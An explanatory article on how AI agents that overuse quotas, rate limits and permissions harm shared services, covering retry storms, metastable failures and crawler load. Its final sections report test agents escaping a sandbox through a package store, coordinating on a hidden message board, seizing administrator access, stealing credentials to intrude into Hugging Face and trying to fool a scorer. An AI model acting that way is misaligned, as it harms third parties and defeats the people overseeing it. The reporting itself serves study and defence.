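# How AI agents that ignore quotas, rate limits and permissions can damage shared systems

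## What are quotas, rate limits and permissions, and how can an agent break them?

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software. Much of that software is a shared service whose operator usually caps how much each customer can use. Suppose a firm runs five agents on one account with a language-model provider, and the provider allows the account five requests a second. Four of the agents answer staff questions, sort invoices and check code, and together they send about two requests a second. An employee then asks the fifth to summarise 30,000 archived documents, and it starts sending fifty requests a second. Within half a second, the provider begins rejecting requests from all five agents, because it counts the account's traffic as a whole. The archive job would take 100 minutes even if it had the entire allowance, and the other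 four agents mostly fail at their work for at least that long.

### The terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop. A language model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The report uses "plans" to describe output that people would associate with planning in a human, without implying understanding or intent.

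The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that is responsible for it, in this case the firm. A shared resource is a service, account, budget or system that several parties use, where one party's use can leave less for the rest. Agents mostly reach such resources through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. Each request includes a credential, a secret such as a key or token that proves an identity to the service. If the five agents all send the same key, the provider cannot tell them apart.

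A permission is a rule about which actions an identity may take on which resource. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, an ordinary member of a project may use the models and create keys for the project, while the project's owner may also add users and set the project's spending limit.

Permissions settle whether an identity may do something at all. Rate limits and quotas settle how much. A rate limit caps use per unit of time, such as requests per minute, and a quota caps total use over a longer period, such as a day's requests or a month's spending. The two often apply together. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft internet standard, give the example of a server that allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. A client that runs at the full permitted rate uses up its day in ten minutes. (Their draft calls both caps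 quotas; the narrower sense is more useful here, because the two run out in different ways.)

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes both kinds of limit. The company caps requests, input text and output text per minute. It also caps monthly spending, at $500 for its lowest standard tier and $200,000 for a much higher one. These limits apply to the customer's whole organisation, though the customer can set lower limits for parts of it. OpenAI also applies its limits by organisation and by project rather than by user, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. A later section covers the choice of whom a limit should apply to, which has large consequences.

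### The token bucket

Many services enforce a rate limit with an algorithm called the token bucket, which is essentially a counter that fills at a steady pace. Its tokens are units of permission to send a request, unrelated to the tokens of text that model providers use to measure and bill usage.

A bucket might hold at most 20 tokens and gain 5 a second, with each request removing one. If a client has sent nothing for a while, the bucket is full and the service accepts 20 requests at once. It refuses the twenty-first because the bucket is empty. A second later the bucket has gained five tokens, so five more requests get through, and the client can continue at five a second indefinitely. If the client stops, the bucket fills again in four seconds.

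Once the bucket is full, EC2, Amazon's server rental service, discards any new tokens, according to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*. A client that sends nothing for an hour can therefore send a burst of only 20 requests, even though it could have sent 18,000 during that hour. A bucket with *b* tokens holds min(20, *b* + 5*s*) after *s* seconds without requests, and the service accepts at most 20 + 5*s* requests over any *s* seconds. If the bucket starts full and the client sends requests as fast as the limit allows, the service accepts 320 in the first minute and 300 in each later minute.

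Real settings differ only in the numbers. AWS's *Request throttling* describes one group of requests whose bucket holds 50 tokens and refills at 20 a second, so an empty bucket takes two and a half seconds to fill. The bucket's size sets what AWS calls the burst rate, and the refill rate sets the sustained rate.

The arithmetic also explains what went wrong at the firm that morning. With the archive job under way, the account sends 52 requests a second against a refill of 5. A full bucket of 20 is empty after about 0.4 seconds, and the provider then accepts roughly one request in ten. The four other agents' combined demand was well below the limit, and they used to get two answers a second between them. If requests arrive in random order, they now get one about every five seconds.

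A service may also enforce a per-minute limit over shorter intervals. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is within the limit. It also caps how fast an organisation's use of a model may grow, which it calls a ramp limit, and a sudden bulk job can exceed that cap while still below every other limit.

### The refusal

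HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a standard reply for a client that sends too many requests. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines it as status code 429, "Too Many Requests". The server may attach a Retry-After header, a line of data that gives either the number of seconds to wait or the date after which the client can try again. In the paper's example, a site allows each user 50 requests an hour, and the refusal specifies a wait of 3600 seconds, or one hour.

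The Retry-After header is optional, and so is the 429 response itself. Sending each refusal takes the server some work, so Nottingham and Fielding allow a server under heavy load to drop connections instead. The agent then sees only an unexplained broken connection. A different code, 503, means that the service is overloaded or down for maintenance, and it often carries the same header, as http.dev's *Retry-After* explains. A client may get a 503 without having exceeded any of its own limits.

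Not all 429 replies call for the same response. When an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, Anthropic returns a 429 with no Retry-After header, and every further attempt fails until the first day of the next month unless the customer gets a higher cap. A separate error code distinguishes this case from a short-term rate limit. Software that checks only for the number 429 will treat a wait of three weeks as if it were a few seconds.

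All of this is information for the client. The draft by Polli and colleagues would standardise how servers announce their limits in advance. It states that these announcements do not stop anyone from sending requests, and that servers must still protect themselves. It also allows a server to refuse a client that has kept within the advertised limits.

### Five kinds of conduct

An agent can do harm through heavy use even when it follows every rule. For example, an agent might translate a company's archive overnight while staying just below the rate limit. Nobody forbade the job, but it leaves almost no capacity for a colleague's agent that starts at midnight. The published limits don't entitle the colleague to a share, because Anthropic describes them as maximum usage and guarantees no minimum.

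Blind retrying means resending a refused request without regard to why it was refused or how long the server said to wait. An agent does this if it receives a 429 with a 60-second wait and resends the same request every second. On OpenAI's API, unsuccessful requests count toward the per-minute limit, so each failed retry uses up some of the allowance. OpenAI also warns about retry loops inside other retry loops. If a client library tries each request three times, the agent's own code calls the library three times, and the model repeats the whole step after each error until it has made three attempts, one request becomes 27. The firm's archive job began as heavy use, but it becomes blind retrying once the agent starts to resend requests the provider refused.

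An agent can get around a quota by using extra identities. If it opens three more free accounts with a weather service, it gets four daily allowances when its principal was entitled to one. Nottingham and Fielding's 429 standard doesn't prevent this, because it lets each server decide how to identify a user, such as by login or cookie. Extra keys within one organisation don't raise the limit if the provider counts usage by organisation. A new organisation could bring a new allowance, though Anthropic may start new customers below its standard limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

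Credential rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and withdrawing the old one. It is routine security work, and an agent may have full permission to do it, but rotating a shared credential without coordination can cut off others who use it. For example, if an agent changes the key to the office calendar and tells nobody, the screens outside the meeting rooms go blank because they still use the old key. No one has exceeded a limit, and waiting will not help because the old key will never work again.

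Finally, an agent can act outside its permissions. For example, an agent whose task is to read a shared calendar might delete an old appointment to make room for a new one. If its credential allows only reading, the service rejects the deletion. But credentials often allow more than the principal intended. If this one also allows deletion, the service carries out the request like any other valid one, and only someone who knows the agent's instructions can tell that it broke a rule.

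### Three causes

The conduct alone does not reveal why it happened, and the remedy depends on the why.

In many cases, an agent breaks a limit simply because of a fault or a bad instruction. A programmer forgets to give a loop a stopping point, or an employee asks for a job "as fast as possible" without considering the others who share the account. The agent may also have no information about the limit. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) argue that the common frameworks for running several agents together treat the model API as if it were unlimited, providing tools to combine agents but few to divide capacity among them. They propose a scheduler to fix this, but their criticism does not depend on whether the scheduler works.

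Competition between principals can cause the same overload even when no agent malfunctions. For example, two firms may use the same public data service, and each may set its agents to fetch as much as they can before the other does. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by taking more, but all are worse off if all do so. Debugging either firm's agents would not prevent the overload, because they already work as their owners intend. According to Reid and colleagues, the problem changes when a system spans several organisations. A firm that runs every agent in a system can change any of them, but when several firms run the agents, no firm can change them all, and misaligned incentives cause new failures.

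The remaining cause is an agent that puts its task above a rule it knows. For example, an agent limited to 100 searches makes another because its report is unfinished. "Knows" here means that the rule was in the text the model was working from when it acted. This can be hard to establish. Reid and colleagues note that language models lose track of a task over long contexts, so a breach late in a long session may be a lapse, which belongs with the faults. It is stronger evidence of this cause if the model mentions the rule in its output and then breaks it.

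### How agents differ from older automated clients

Badly written scripts overloaded servers long before language models existed, and rule-based automation also runs in loops. But these older clients mostly send what their programmers wrote, so an operator can work out the load beforehand. An agent chooses its calls as it goes. Agyemang and colleagues put a single coding-agent session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls, a range so wide that any budget is a guess. Running in a loop also lets an agent change its approach after a failure, which is much of the loop's value. But after a refusal that would simply stop a script, an agent may look for another tool, account or key.

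Agents also work without the pauses that keep human use moderate, and one person can start many copies at once. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran eleven coding agents in parallel on one Anthropic key. Three failed partway, after about 45,000 tokens each, and the other eight finished because their requests happened to fall at different moments. The team judged that starting the agents five seconds apart would have let all eleven finish. This is only one incident, and the provider's rate limit may not have caused it, since the errors were two broken connections and one gateway failure rather than 429 refusals, and all the traffic passed through a single proxy. Whatever the cause, an agent that fails mid-session typically cannot resume where it stopped, and starting over uses the same allowance again.

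Some coding tools give an agent access to the files and command line on a developer's own machine, so the agent may also be able to use the keys and signed-in accounts kept there. Its requests then look like the developer's to the services behind those accounts. They also carry the developer's permissions, which cover the developer's whole job, though the agent's task may need only a small part of them.

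## How does one client's overuse harm everyone else?

In the opening example, the provider enforced a limit on the firm's account, so once the archive job had used it up, the provider refused requests from the firm's other agents. Some services have no such limit, or set it higher than their machines can handle. When one client sends too many requests to such a service, requests queue and everyone waits longer.

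### Delay near full capacity

The simplest model of a queue, known as M/M/1, has one server that handles requests one at a time. If the server can complete μ requests a second and λ arrive, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting and service together, is 1/(μ − λ) seconds. For a server that can complete 100 a second, the formula gives these values:

| Arrivals per second | Mean time in system | Mean number of requests in system |
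|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 1 |
| 80 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 95 | 200 ms | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and ordinary users send 80. If an agent adds 15, it accounts for less than a sixth of the traffic, but everyone's average delay quadruples. This happens because requests arrive in random clumps, and the server can clear the queue behind a clump only with its spare capacity, three quarters of which the agent has used up. If a second agent then adds only 4 requests a second, the average delay rises another fivefold, to one second.

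The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that service times vary at random (with an exponential distribution), that the queue has no maximum length and that no client gives up waiting. If every request took exactly 10 ms to serve, the mean time at 95 arrivals a second would be 105 ms rather than 200. Agents that all start on the hour arrive in bigger clumps than the model assumes, which makes the delay worse. In both cases, the delay still climbs steeply near full capacity. At 100 or more arrivals a second, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles. At 120 arrivals a second, the queue grows by 20 requests every second, and after a minute a new request has 12 seconds of work ahead of it.

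A client can also tie up a service with few requests if each one takes long enough. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, gives the example of a service with 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and answers each in 100 ms, so only 100 threads are normally busy. Then 5% of the requests stop completing, and each holds its thread until a 100-second deadline. Those requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so about 80% of all requests fail. A single agent could cause this by sending just the 50 stuck requests a second, which a rate limit might well allow.

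### Retry storms

A service can keep its queue short by refusing requests it has no room for, but many clients will send them again. A retry storm is overload that clients sustain or worsen by repeating failed requests.

Take a service that can answer 100 requests a second and refuses the excess at random, at no cost to itself. Clients send 120 new requests a second. Without retries, the service refuses 20 of them, or one in six. Now let each client retry up to three times, and let *p* be the share of attempts that the service refuses once the load has settled. A request fails for good only if all four attempts fail, which happens with probability *p*⁴. The service is working at capacity, so the requests that eventually succeed must add up to 100 a second:

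120 × (1 − *p*⁴) = 100, so *p*⁴ = 1/6 and *p* ≈ 0.64.

The service therefore accepts 36% of the attempts it receives. Since it accepts 100 a second, it must be receiving about 277.

The retries have more than doubled the load without helping clients as a group. The service still answers 100 requests a second, and 20 still fail, now after four attempts each. But each client still benefits from retrying. If nobody else retried, a client that made four attempts would fail about once in 1,300 requests instead of once in six. When everyone else retries, a client that makes only one attempt fails 64% of the time. This is the kind of social dilemma described earlier, and it can arise from default settings that nobody chose with other users in mind.

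Refusing a request also takes work. If it takes a tenth as much as answering one, the same calculation gives a load of about 350 attempts a second, of which the service answers only 72. Without retries, it would have answered 98.

An excess of 1% is enough to start the process. In another of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. Clients retry the 100 failed requests a second later, so 200 fail, then 300, and so on. Google's example client makes up to ten attempts per request, so by the formula above the load would settle near 27,000 requests a second, nearly triple the original traffic.

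Fixed retry intervals can keep clients in step with one another. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that switches to a second model provider when the first one fails, describes 100 requests moving at once to a provider that allows 15 a minute. If each one retries every two seconds, the provider receives up to 3,000 requests a minute. The study reports a lasting lockout at the second provider and attributes it to the constant retrying, but retrying alone isn't enough to cause one. A token bucket that ignored refused requests would still let 15 through each minute and clear all 100 in about seven minutes. For the lockout to last, something else must be involved, such as a provider that counts failed attempts toward its limit, as OpenAI does. The study also reports crashes in its own proxy, the program that relayed the requests, which may have caused part of the failure.

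The nested retry loops described earlier can also span separate systems. In Google's example, a web page calls a frontend server, which calls a backend, which calls a database. If the page, frontend and backend each make up to four attempts, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database. This worst case occurs when the database keeps failing and is least able to handle the extra calls.

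### Overload that outlasts its cause

When refusing a request takes the server almost no work, a retry storm dies down soon after new demand falls below capacity. Timeouts can keep it going. Suppose the service queues every request, and clients wait 10 seconds before giving up and trying again. With 120 requests arriving each second and 100 leaving, the queue reaches 1,000 after 50 seconds. Requests that arrive after that wait more than 10 seconds, so the server is still processing them after their clients have given up.

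Later, new demand falls to 90 requests a second, which the server could normally handle. But every attempt is still timing out, so each request still leads to four attempts. The server receives 360 attempts a second and can process only 100, so the queue keeps growing. New demand would have to drop below 25 requests a second before the queue began to shrink.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure, in which a trigger overloads the system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) extends the framework. In its terms, a system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload, and vulnerable if it runs well only until such an overload occurs. The server in the example is stable below 25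 requests a second and vulnerable between 25 and 100.

Operators run systems in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, it can support 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

Brooker (2021) objected on his blog that Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of metastable failures, since such problems were already well known in fields like control systems and operations research. Huang and colleagues also say the phenomenon is old, and that engineers had used names for it such as "persistent congestion" and "death spiral". The objection is about credit and doesn't change how these failures work. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025)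 describes one on a single server receiving an average of 9.5 requests a second. After a brief spike filled the queue to about 100 requests, the failure rate stayed high for more than 600 seconds.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. The reports varied in detail, so the team relied on judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. One of the 21 is the outage of 7 December 2021 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An increase in capacity triggered a hidden software bug, which caused a spike in load, and retries kept the system overloaded. The outage lasted 9.3 hours and affected several of the company's main services. Engineers ended it by redistributing the load and rejecting some of it.

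Losing servers can overload a service just as extra traffic can. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because the few servers still running receive all of it. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second for the crashes to stop.

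### Overloaded language-model servers

Recent experiments have produced metastable failures in the servers that agents depend on. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested an inference engine, the software that runs a language model on a graphics processor. Calls arrived at 60% of the engine's capacity, apart from a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. The client waited up to 120 seconds for each answer and made up to four attempts.

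Service returned to normal eight to nine minutes after the surge with retries off, but with retries on, none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge succeeded. For most of that time, the engine was completing work at more than 95% of its capacity, but that work was for clients that had already given up. Four attempts per call had raised the load from 0.6 to about 2.4 times capacity.

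In Zhang and Wang's tests, stopping work on a request when its client disconnected did not restore service on any of three models while clients kept retrying. On the model they studied most closely, the engine delivered only 13–15% of the calls that arrived after the surge. It typically began processing a retry less than half a second before that retry's deadline, and then had to abandon it.

The failure depended on the size of the surge. After a surge at 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered even with retries on, because the backlog was about 54 seconds of work, well within the 120-second deadline. With a 600-second deadline, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes of work to set off the same loop. The traffic was synthetic and the client followed a single retry policy, so the experiment shows how the failure works but not how often it happens in practice.

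Huang and Liu (2026) found in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* that agents can also cause a metastable failure without any retries. At each step, an agent sends its whole conversation back to the model. To avoid reprocessing it all, the server keeps its earlier calculations in a cache. Partway through one session in their experiment, reading the input took about 0.15 seconds with the cache and about 2 seconds without it.

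The cache has limited room, and it fills up when the service slows because sessions stay open longer. The number of open sessions is roughly the number that start each second, times the steps in each, times the seconds per step, including the agent's pause. In the experiment, 0.035 sessions started each second, each had 25 steps, and the agent paused for about 5 seconds between steps. If the server also takes 5 seconds per step, about nine sessions are open at once. If it takes 20 seconds, about 22 are open, but the cache had room for only about 18. The server then discards one session's data to make room for another's, and has to recalculate the discarded data when the first session takes its next step. This slows the service further, so even more sessions stay open.

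Huang and Liu ran the experiment in 12 pairs. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, but one also received a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst collapsed. Its throughput fell by more than half, and it stayed collapsed for the remaining 70 minutes. The collapsed runs ended with 109 to 159 open sessions, compared with 5 to 9 in the paired runs without the burst. When the researchers turned the cache off and sent a similar burst at a load the slower server could handle, the backlog later shrank, which supports their explanation.

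The service was slow even for users who arrived long after the burst. The backlog would have stopped growing only if new sessions had fallen from 0.035 a second to somewhere between 0.010 and 0.014. In two other pairs of runs, both runs collapsed, so a server at this load can fail without a deliberate burst. The study simulated the sessions and includes no evidence from a live service.

### One allowance for a whole organisation

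Agents that share an account can fail even when the provider has plenty of capacity. *The Noisy Neighbor Is You*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a customer chatbot that starts failing because another team's job, summarising a few hundred thousand old documents, has used up the allowance of the account they share. The post names no company and seems to be an illustration rather than a record of a particular incident.

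According to the post, the cause was a small change, an increase from 4 parallel workers to 40. Suppose the account may process 300,000 tokens of text a minute and the chatbot needs 60,000. If each worker sends a 5,000-token prompt, the first round uses 200,000 tokens, and a second would exceed the limit. If answers arrive in a few seconds, the workers use up the minute's allowance almost at once. If the provider refills the allowance continuously, 5,000 tokens become available each second, enough for one worker's prompt. The chatbot then competes with 40 workers for those tokens, and the provider cannot tell which request has a customer waiting.

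The providers' documentation supports the main point, since Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits for the whole organisation. But the post goes too far when it says a shared budget leaves each team with no guaranteed minimum. The firm could have kept some of the allowance free by capping the document job with one of the lower internal limits that Anthropic offers, though someone would have had to set the cap before the job began.

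The cause is also hard to find. The chatbot's team sees a run of 429 errors but no new release and no increase in its own traffic. The cause is in another team's code, which the engineers investigating may never have seen.

### Cost, lost work and lockouts

An overloaded service can be expensive to run even when it delivers almost nothing. In Zhang and Wang's detailed tests of cancellation, 79–85% of the prompt text that the engine processed belonged to requests it later abandoned. Whoever rents the processor pays for that work. An operator who relied on the engine's standard usage counter would have missed a third to a half of all the prompt text processed, because the counter includes a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears.

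Retries can also add to a customer's bill. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, warns that synchronised retries can run up charges for partial answers. Its evidence is the *ContinuityBench* tests and a simulation, so the size of these charges remains unclear.

For agents, the lost work can matter more than the charge. Agyemang and colleagues saw three coding agents fail after using about 135,000 tokens between them, which comes to about $2 at the $15 per million input tokens they quote for the most expensive model. The failures also wasted around 15 minutes. But an agent that stops halfway may have changed some files and not others, and a person or another agent then has to work out which changes are complete.

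Telling agents never to retry would make such losses more common. In a simulation of the same incident, Agyemang and colleagues found that seven of eleven agents failed when their scheduler's retries were off, and none failed when all the scheduler's features were on. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they could not recover from, so the result is weak evidence of failure rates in real use, but it shows why clients retry despite the harm to others. To retry safely, clients must wait longer between attempts and slow down when a service is congested, which a later section covers.

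If a provider suspends a shared account because of one agent's traffic, the other agents on it also lose access, even though they did nothing wrong. A monthly spending cap can have the same effect even when the provider doesn't suspect abuse. One runaway job that reaches the cap on the 10th can stop all the organisation's agents for the rest of the month.

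## What damage have AI agents and crawlers done to shared systems so far?

Crawlers account for most of the damage that operators have measured. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, and many now do so to collect training data for language models. Most crawlers are not agents, because they follow links by a fixed procedure instead of having a model choose each step. But too many requests slow a server down whether they come from crawlers or agents, so the damage from crawlers gives an idea of what heavy automated use can do. Damage by agents has a shorter history and fewer measurements, but it includes one very serious case.

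### Websites under crawlers

When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, could handle that, but many visitors also played a 90-minute video of Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of the foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, argue that the network should have had room for this. Crawlers had already taken up part of the spare capacity. The bandwidth used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because automated programs were copying pictures for AI models.

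Crawlers also cost more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently read articles in data centres near its readers and fetches everything else from a central one, which costs more. People tend to read the same popular articles, while crawlers also read obscure ones. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures describe the same traffic, a bot's page view is roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

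The foundation may have contributed to the problem. HaeB, who works on the *Signpost*, the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper, argued this in a comment on the paper's reprint of the article. Considerate bulk users of Wikipedia's text download a ready-made copy, called a dump, instead of requesting pages one by one. But there had been no public dump of the image collection for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted all the images had to scrape them. Mueller replied that scrapers tend to use one tool for every website, and that they were also taking material already available as dumps. An image dump would probably help researchers and volunteers, but many commercial crawlers would keep scraping anyway.

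A year later, Tweed (2026) wrote that the load was still "unsustainable" in *New global API rate limits*, which announced limits across all of Wikimedia's APIs. About a third of API requests at the time came from clients that did not identify themselves, so the foundation had nobody to contact about them.

For a smaller host, the bill can be the main harm. One crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month from Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, and the bandwidth cost $5,000. *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (Willison, 2024) quotes these figures from a statement by Eric Holscher of Read the Docs. The download averaged about 225 megabits a second over the month. In April 2025, Wikimedia began asking each client that downloads its media files to stay below 25 megabits a second.

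At SourceHut, which hosts code, the crawlers mostly took up staff time. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, its founder, DeVault (2025), wrote that for months he had spent between 20% and 100% of his time each week dealing with them. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator at kernel.org, where Linux developers share their code, replied that this was no exaggeration and that dealing with bots took up much of the working day there too.

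In March 2025, SourceHut kept an incident notice open for 168 hours and 30 minutes. The incident log lists that whole period as downtime, although the site was not down for a week (SourceHut, 2025). SourceHut described the problem as contained. Only the web pages were affected, and the API and direct access to code were expected to work normally. The defences caused harm too, by making some pages unusable for visitors who had not logged in. SourceHut also blocked several entire cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, so customers of those providers who had done nothing wrong had to write in and ask for an exception.

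Libraries and museums report similar trouble. For *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, Shearer and Walk (2025) surveyed the members of COAR, an association of open-access repositories, and received 66 responses. Over 90% of respondents had had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to a summary by the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. In another survey, of museums, libraries and archives, 39 of 43 institutions had seen their traffic rise, and 27 of the 39 attributed the rise at least partly to AI training bots. According to the report on that survey, hosted by New York University's Engelberg Center, the results have a strong response bias, because institutions with bot trouble had more reason to answer.

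*University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reported in November 2026 that bots were still slowing or crashing academic library sites. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill counted 11,329 searches for Finnish music in a single day in 2025, according to *University libraries warn AI data-scraping bots are overwhelming services* (Head Topics, 2026), a news digest compiled partly by software. That averages about one search every eight seconds. Requests for ordinary pages at that rate would slow few servers, but a complex catalogue search takes much more work, and the count covers only one subject.

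### Agents among the visitors

AI systems also fetch web pages when a user asks them for something. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) reports daily requests to the journal's own site, grouped by the name each program gives when it visits. Crawlers gathering training data for OpenAI and Anthropic made about 2,800 requests a day in total, while programs fetching pages for those companies' users made about 16,200.

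These fetches may come from an agent in the middle of a task or from a chatbot looking up one page, and the names do not distinguish the two. The list has no count for the agent that browses from Anthropic's own servers. Requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are listed as unverified when they come from users' own computers. On this one site, requests made for users outnumber training crawls nearly six to one, but the agents' share of those requests is unknown.

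After several organisations disclosed break-ins by AI agents, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own records for similar activity. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports that agents that it believes OpenAI operated made millions of requests to its APIs and crawled millions of pages. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets the public search a large database of facts. It is unclear what task the agents were doing, because a website receives an agent's requests but not its instructions.

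The foundation thinks this heavy use may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May 2026, though the outage may have had other causes. If the agents did contribute, they harmed everyone else who relied on the service.

The agents also acted outside their permissions. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the volunteer community approves, but nobody had sought approval for these agents. The software accepted their edits anyway, because wikis let almost anyone edit. Nearly all the edits were tests in practice areas, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently in an attempt to misuse it. Agents also tried to compromise a public note-taking service but failed. The foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data, but its staff still had to investigate, and it complained that this was difficult.

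Agents and other AI coding tools can also strain a service through the code they write. Many code hosts offer automatic builds, which compile and test a project on the host's machines whenever someone uploads a change. SourceHut (2026) complains about "vibe coded" projects, in which a person describes a program and a language model writes most of it. It finds that these projects tend to have needlessly complex builds, more code and frequent uploads, and that the extra load can lead to outages. Outages also affect the host's other customers, even though the project's owner asked only for a program.

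SourceHut gives no figures for this, and it says its reasons for restricting AI-written code from September 2026 are more political and ethical than technical, so its account is weak evidence about load. It has dealt with automated overuse of its builds before. DeVault recalls that SourceHut began charging for builds around 2021 because people were using them to mine cryptocurrency. Head Topics reports that the University of Victoria in Canada has announced it will block autonomous AI agents from its information systems.

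### A package store becomes a message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts of the break-in appeared that August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

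The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each one received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to prove it could exploit the flaw by retrieving a secret string. The instructions prohibited getting the string any other way. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from an internal store called Artifactory. Many of the agents used the same credential.

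The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a file it could not find and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own.

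The agents didn't have to break in to post the notes, because the shared credential already let every agent write to the store. OpenAI had provided that access only for installing software, so the agents were going beyond what OpenAI intended, but the service treated each request as valid.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped by information on the message board. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test used another flaw to gain administrator powers over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

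A week later, the agents' sustained traffic overloaded the store. It became unavailable late on 4 July, including to any other research job that needed packages from it. OpenAI staff who investigated the outage discovered that agents had administrator access, a much more serious breach of permissions that had gone on for eight days.

OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs, and blocked the flaws it had found. According to METR, it then switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory with none of the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July.

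### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when the tests resumed, and a new message board appeared the next day. METR found that agents could post to it with only the permissions needed to install packages. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

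Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, through another flaw in Artifactory. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Hugging Face's systems treated any request carrying one of these credentials as if the credential's owner had sent it. The agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own software, and on 11 July they began running commands on its production systems.

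In under 13 hours, the agents went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of which they put in public repositories. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocuous description, but the change never became part of the code. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

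The agents also took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put online, and used it to launch part of the attack. They stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted software image in the package store with one of their own. Any job that requested the image afterwards could have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

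The intrusion involved little traffic. Dubach counted 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July in Hugging Face's timeline, or about three a minute. The archive job that crowded out a firm's other agents in the opening example sent fifty requests a second. A rate limit low enough to stop the intruders would have blocked many ordinary users too. Wikimedia received millions of requests and suffered at most a partial outage.

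### Why the agents did it

The agents apparently did not intend to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking online for solutions to their test.

METR studied the agents' messages and chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. It found that agents had worked out the secret strings within hours, without exploiting the flaws they were supposed to exploit. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues that might help them fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed with the strings they already had.

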